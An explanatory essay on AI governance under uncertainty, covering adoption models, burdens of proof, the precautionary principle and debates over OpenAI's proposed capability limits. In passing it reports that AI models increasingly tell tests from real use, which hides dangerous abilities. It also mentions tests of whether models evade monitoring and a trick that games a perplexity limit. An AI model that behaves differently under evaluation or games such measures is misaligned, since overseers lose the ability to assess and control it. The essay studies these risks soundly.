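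Surprisingly, a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly if the damage it could do would exceed its output. Faster growth also makes a disaster worse, while most of the benefits lie so far in the future that a few years of delay loses little. When the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology sooner. Private firms adopt too quickly whether the technology's growth rate is high or low, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with taxes, or by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

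They describe their model as a first attempt and say its parameter values are highly uncertain. Growth in the model has to stay below the discount rate, 4% in the example, so it doesn't cover the explosive growth that some forecasters expect. They also assume that society learns equally fast no matter how few sectors use the technology. And they use the model to argue for holding back the technology, which would otherwise spread on its own, and that argument gives a ministry no reason to delay its preparations.

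Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, challenges the assumption he calls "lab learning" by asking what happens if harms come to light only through use. His model has two periods, and the chance of detecting a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

Suppose that full adoption brings benefits of 1 per period, that there is a 20% chance of damage of 4 per period, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. The best level of adoption in the first period then depends on how people learn and whether they can go back:

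| How harms come to light | Can society reverse adoption? | Best adoption in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Yes | 100% |
| Through use | No | About 69% |
| In the lab, with a 50% chance of detection | No | 0% |

All three rows have the same benefits and the same probability of harm. Gans also finds that learning can justify adopting a reversible technology that would otherwise not be worth adopting. With these numbers, learning raises the chance of harm below which adoption is worthwhile from 25% to about 39%, because society can stop in the second period if things go wrong. But this argument is weak for harms that could be fatal the first time they appear, since nobody would be able to use the lesson.

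Testing can provide some of the information without a general release. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether a system may go straight to the public or must begin in a restricted trial, and then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw it.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both through use and over time. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants, only that it undervalues harms to others or gains too much from success. The paper proves that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in, gives the best worst-case guarantee. A firm that scales up more slowly than the limit allows does so because of something it has learned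 or expects to learn, and its caution never leaves the public worse off than if the regulator had controlled the technology directly. If the technology has finitely many possible levels, the adaptive limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

The proof assumes that the regulator knows the initial probability that the technology is dangerous. The regulator needs this probability to work out the speed limit. If a government's advisers could offer only a range, as the labour ministry's advisers did for early AI, then before setting a limit the government would have to choose a rule for making decisions when probabilities are unknown.

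## Who has to prove what in AI policy

Institutions often have to decide before anyone agrees on the probabilities, and many settle such cases with a burden of proof. It specifies who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and it sets a standard of proof, which is how much evidence is enough. Karnofsky asked whether believing a surprising forecast requires unusually strong evidence. In policy, the question is what a government or company has to show before it may act.

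### How much evidence is enough

Suppose a government is considering a measure that will turn out to be needed with probability *p*. Let *C* be the cost of acting needlessly and *B* the net gain from acting when the measure is needed. Then:

E(act) − E(don't act) = *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is positive when:

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *B*)

For the labour ministry, needless preparation costs 10, and preparation saves 80 if AI comes early. The threshold is 10/(10 + 80), or 1/9, the same break-even point as before.

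The formula also explains why courts have more than one standard of proof. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, *C* is 10, *B* is 1, and a court should convict only if the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. In a dispute over money, a mistake is about equally bad whichever side it favours, so the threshold is one half.

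An official who wants proof beyond reasonable doubt before preparing for early AI borrows the first of these standards. With *B* at 80, a threshold of 10/11 would be right only if needless preparation cost 800. Even "more likely than not" would require a cost of 80, eight times the figure in the ministry's table.

It follows that "AI regulation" as a whole has no single standard of proof. The figures below are illustrative, apart from the ministry's.

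| Measure | Cost if needless | Gain if needed | Act if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI companies report safety incidents | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Build the ministry's new system | 10 | 80 | 11% |
| Stop training larger models for a year | 60 | 90 | 40% |

Drastic measures need stronger evidence, as people often say, if they impose a greater burden than milder ones and achieve no more. But if a measure twice as drastic also does twice as much good when it is needed, it requires no stronger evidence.

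### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive

The default hardly matters to someone with a single value of *p*, since it decides only exact ties, but it matters a great deal to the ministry, whose advisers' range contains the threshold. Neither side can show that every prior in that range supports its option, so whichever side bears the burden of proof loses. This is Bewley's rule, with the burden of proof determining which option counts as the status quo.

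Gilboa and colleagues compare their two rankings to criminal and civil courts. A criminal court convicts only when it expects it could convince others that the verdict is right. Many cases remain doubtful by this standard, and they end in the default verdict of "not guilty". Civil courts treat the two parties more symmetrically and have no obvious default, so they must decide even when their reasons are less robust. A claimant still loses an exact tie, but exact ties are rare. The analogy is loose, because the second ranking in their model compares worst cases, and judges don't weigh a contract dispute that way.

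They also point out that law and science treat unproven claims differently. The law treats someone whose guilt is unproven exactly like someone who has proved their innocence. Scientists, who can stay silent when the evidence is poor, should not treat an unrefuted hypothesis as proved. The ministry would make this mistake if it kept its old system because the case for early AI is unproven, and then stopped monitoring AI because it "isn't coming soon".

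The presumption of innocence makes sense in criminal law because the state is powerful and prison is terrible. A benefits system has no right to a similar presumption in its favour. AI companies have a better claim to one because regulation restricts what they may do, but the people their products might harm have claims too.

### The precautionary principle

The best-known attempt to reverse the burden of proof comes from environmental law. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This *precautionary principle* lowers the standard of proof but does not specify who bears the burden. The stronger Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998, puts the burden on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity.

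The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weaker version, but in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) he objects that the stronger one forbids every option, including doing nothing. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from side effects, but it leaves some without a drug that would have saved them. The ministry would have the same problem. It can't show that waiting is harmless, because AI may come early, or that preparing is harmless, because AI may come late. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. They are especially alert to losses from their present position, so in practice the principle can favour the status quo.

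In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner replies that the precautionary principle makes sense within limits. He interprets it as maximin and takes three conditions for its use from John Rawls: people must lack reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the options they reject must have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, so that nobody can demand precautions against every danger they can imagine.

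The ministry plausibly meets these conditions. Its advisers can't agree on a probability, and enough forecasters take early AI seriously to make it a realistic possibility. Preparing guarantees a payoff of at least −20, and waiting could improve on that by at most 20. Waiting could also lead to a loss of 100, which may be unacceptable if it represents millions of people without an income.

The conditions also prevent one of maxmin's worst results. When early AI brought benefits worth 150 whatever the ministry did, maxmin switched to waiting, because waiting guaranteed a payoff of at least 0. But preparing would yield 130 if AI came early, a gain most ministers would care about, and at worst it would yield −10, an acceptable loss. Two of the conditions therefore fail, so Gardiner's principle does not support waiting, and the ministry still needs another rule to choose.

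Gardiner's version is less helpful when both options could end in disaster. Some people fear that halting AI development would hand control to a hostile government or leave the world without badly needed cures. They would say that the gains from continuing are important, and they could hardly accept the worst outcome of stopping. Sunstein himself defended a narrower principle for catastrophes in *Laws of Fear* (2005), but it too requires people to consider the catastrophes on both sides.

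The requirement that outcomes be realistic sets a modest standard of proof, since someone has to show that the danger is more than conceivable. Once that is shown, a regulator who follows the principle presumes that the worst realistic outcome could happen, whereas one who waits for proof of harm presumes that it won't.

### The evidence dilemma

After a summit in 2023, governments commissioned a report to summarise what scientists know about AI's risks. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

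This resembles minimax regret in that both mistakes count and neither policy is treated as the default. But minimax regret requires the size of each mistake, and the report makes no policy recommendations. A separate United Nations panel, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also co-chairs, leaned further towards early action in July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the panel warned that once the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. In the ministry's example, the panel's claim would mean that the chance of a timely warning, *w*, may be low.

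In 2024, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that governments should adopt "highly committal" policies only if the evidence for the risks meets a high standard, because laws that address poorly understood risks may do more harm than good. In the meantime, they wanted more research, more openness from AI companies and better monitoring of harms. They also wanted governments to work out in advance which findings should lead to which policies.

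For committal policies, this is close to Bewley's rule with current law as the status quo, so the law stays as it is when evidence is missing. The threshold formula supports the group's view to the extent that committal policies are costly and hard to undo. It doesn't support a high standard of evidence for a policy that would also prevent much greater harm.

In reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) agrees that evidence is irreplaceable, but argues that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. AI companies, too, hold much of the relevant evidence and decide how much to release. The paper concludes that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence, and lists 15 ways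 to do so, including registers of AI models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

The history of tobacco shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that everyone who makes one does. Tobacco companies also concealed damning results, whereas nobody is known to have decisive evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. The argument about who holds the evidence is stronger, because the burden of proof affects how much evidence there will be.

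Suppose releasing a new AI system is worth 1 to a company. A thorough independent test costs 0.1 and has a 20% chance of finding a danger that blocks the release.

| Rule | Company's payoff without the test | Company's payoff with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Release is legal unless someone shows danger | 1 | 0.7 |
| Release is illegal until the company shows safety | 0 | 0.7 |

The company tests only under the second rule, because under the first it profits from not knowing whether a release is dangerous. It might still test under the first rule if it expected to pay for the damage, but with these numbers a dangerous release would have to cost it more than 1.5.

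Requiring companies to prove that their models are safe creates a different problem, because they will prefer tests they expect to pass. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up in testing. They also describe companies that gave themselves only part of the benefit of the doubt. In 2025, several could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. Adding safeguards cost far less than cancelling the releases would have, so the companies needed much less evidence to justify it.

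Most of the evidence-gathering measures that Casper and colleagues want are also less burdensome than a ban. Both sides can therefore support many of them while disagreeing about bans, so their disagreement is narrower than it appears from the slogans. Bommasani and Casper both worked on the International AI Safety Report, as did Sayash Kapoor, who doubts that anyone can supply the probability that the threshold formula requires.

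### If the probabilities are too unreliable to use

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to estimate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. The first is to use past records, as insurers do for car accidents, but no comparable record exists for extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from theory, as astronomers do when they use the laws of physics to predict an asteroid's path, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third is to rely on forecasters' judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can measure how good forecasters are at judging such rare and unprecedented events, so their estimates look more precise than they are.

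They add an argument about legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and it shouldn't rest that justification on a number that many of them can reasonably reject. This argument does more than the first to determine the burden of proof. The concern for freedom puts the burden on those who want restrictions, whereas unreliable probabilities, like a wide set of priors, favour neither side.

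In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no damage, if the assumptions behind them were wrong. They oppose attempts to confine powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because these would concentrate power and fail badly if the technology leaked. Their approach is close to robust satisficing, in which a policy must do acceptably well across many futures.

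The dual-use benefits system is the kind of measure they might favour. It costs 6 if AI comes late and saves 78 if AI comes early, so it is worthwhile if *p* exceeds 6/84, or about 7%. Resilience has lowered the threshold from 11%, but a ministry with limited money still has to decide whether the chance of early AI justifies the expense. Someone who refuses to name a probability and keeps the old system makes the same choice as someone who thinks the chance is below 7%.

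Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is also stronger against estimates of extinction than against timelines. Forecasters can't build a track record on extinction, but people can check their forecasts of AI's abilities and revenue within months, as Todd did. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience over restriction relies partly on their own forecast that AI's effects will spread through the economy over decades. Resilience would be much less adequate if transformative AI arrived within a few years and the first serious failure were irreversible. When evidence is missing, they presume that AI will develop like earlier general-purpose technologies. They argue for this at length, but it is no more certain than the forecasts they criticise.

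### A treaty against building superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take the opposite view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They call for an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. Powerful computer chips would have to be kept where inspectors can monitor them, and the limit for unmonitored use might be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. It would be illegal to publish research on more efficient AI methods. If a country built a secret data centre and diplomacy failed, the other parties would have to be willing to destroy it, even at the risk of war.

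The treaty resembles an extreme version of the precautionary principle, because it sets a burden of proof that no developer could meet today. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for it by claiming that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die, rather than by appealing to ignorance. A person who believes this claim doesn't need maxmin or a reversed burden of proof, because maximising expected payoff under a single prior also supports the treaty, provided it has a reasonable chance of working.

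The burden of proof matters more to readers who find the argument worrying but unproved. Under maxmin, they might support the treaty because extinction is the worst outcome. Under the threshold formula, *B* would be so large that even a small probability would be enough. Both arguments are incomplete if they leave out the treaty's own dangers. A strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a catastrophic war, and that risk belongs in *C*. *B* is also small if countries could easily evade the treaty. The treaty's advocates therefore have something to prove too, even if AI developers have more.

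Direct evidence will be scarce because nobody can safely build a superintelligence to test whether it kills everyone. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used the book's argument to test a method for judging whether decision-makers understand what they are deciding. They find that arguments must be connected to facts at every level of uncertainty, but that the kind of connection changes. It may consist of direct measurements when the system is familiar, but for superintelligence it may have to rely on theoretical arguments about how such systems work, whose individual parts people can still check.

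### Altman and Brockman's limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a burden of proof that developers could in principle meet. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

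At each limit, this resembles Bewley's rule with staying put as the status quo, so the company may not proceed if the evidence is inconclusive. Below the limit, the default is to proceed. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and developers need no special proof to do so. Who bears the burden of proof therefore depends on where the limit is. If the first limit were two generations of models away, companies could build both generations before they had to show anything new.

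Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be. They do say that it should depend on whether people can still monitor what AI models do, and they suggest *perplexity* as a way to measure progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model reads *N* pieces of text in order and gives the *i*th piece a probability of *q*ᵢ just before seeing it, then:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *q*ᵢ

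perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Better models score lower on both, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity. Companies measure perplexity after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model is rewarded for doing well and so learns to solve problems and act as an assistant.

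Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes shared measures and publishes his own company's figures, but objects to using loss as the yardstick. He agrees on the burden of proof, arguing that because researchers are uncertain about alignment, AI must not be allowed to improve itself without human oversight. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores he relies on for four OpenAI models, which come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

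| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. o3's advantage came largely from reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan concludes that a model with a low loss is at least fairly capable, but one with a higher loss may be too.

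A policy can also assume that nothing changes if it measures progress only by a model's loss. Someone who watched only the loss would have thought that almost nothing changed between GPT-4o and o3. If a rule required proof only when the loss fell, a company whose models were improving rapidly in other ways would not have to prove anything.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used models that anyone can download to estimate how much a company could improve its models under a limit on perplexity. Among models with the same perplexity after pretraining, ability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, the limit would slow progress by about half at most. It could slow progress less if companies put more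 effort into reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's concern that companies would have an incentive to do this, even though such training is particularly difficult to keep safe.

According to Faisal, Kaplan would add other measures, including a score for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. If crossing a limit on any one of these were enough to require proof of safety, the rule would resemble maxmin, because the outcome would depend on the most worrying measure. A dangerous model would be less likely to pass, but a single faulty measure would be more likely to stop a safe one.

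### What would count as proof?

A company that reaches a limit could offer a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case addresses whether the system is safe more directly than a loss figure does, but it is easier to manipulate. For this reason, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, prefer a concrete number to a promise to write a good safety case. Numbers can mislead too. A company could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would easily spot this trick, but there may be subtler ones.

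Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. If the limit were lifted or a company broke it, the unused discoveries might allow a sudden jump in ability. They still think the limit would do good, because they believe the case for slowing down is already clear. They want it mainly to slow development, so it doesn't need to identify when AI becomes dangerous.

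Barrett and colleagues describe a newer weakness in safety cases. A well-argued document used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. Now AI can write much of it, and companies are under pressure to decide quickly, so a coherent safety case may exist without anyone understanding it. The paper proposes that whoever approves a system also show that they can explain the safety argument, predict how the system will behave, and revise their view when challenged. They would have to list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. The team designed tests for this but hasn't yet tried them on real decision-makers.

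Under such a requirement, ignorance about an AI system would count against releasing it. A company couldn't argue that nobody had shown the system to be dangerous if nobody understood it well enough to find out. Whether this would be too strict depends on the alternatives to releasing the system. Refusing approval for a new coding assistant might do little harm if an older one worked well enough, while refusing approval for a system that detects cyberattacks could leave hospitals exposed.

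Someone other than the developer also has to judge the evidence. Kaplan suggests that outside auditors work inside AI companies, where they could examine models that the public can't use. Larsen and colleagues likewise want a reasonable third party to run any limit on perplexity. Altman and Brockman named no judge and no penalty, but their proposal is a public commitment that other companies and governments could build on. The education researcher Stephen Downes is too dismissive when he calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). Companies do sometimes hold back without the threat of a penalty. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks in November. But a burden of proof determines who loses when the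 evidence falls short, and under the proposal as published, a company that passed a limit without adequate evidence would lose nothing.
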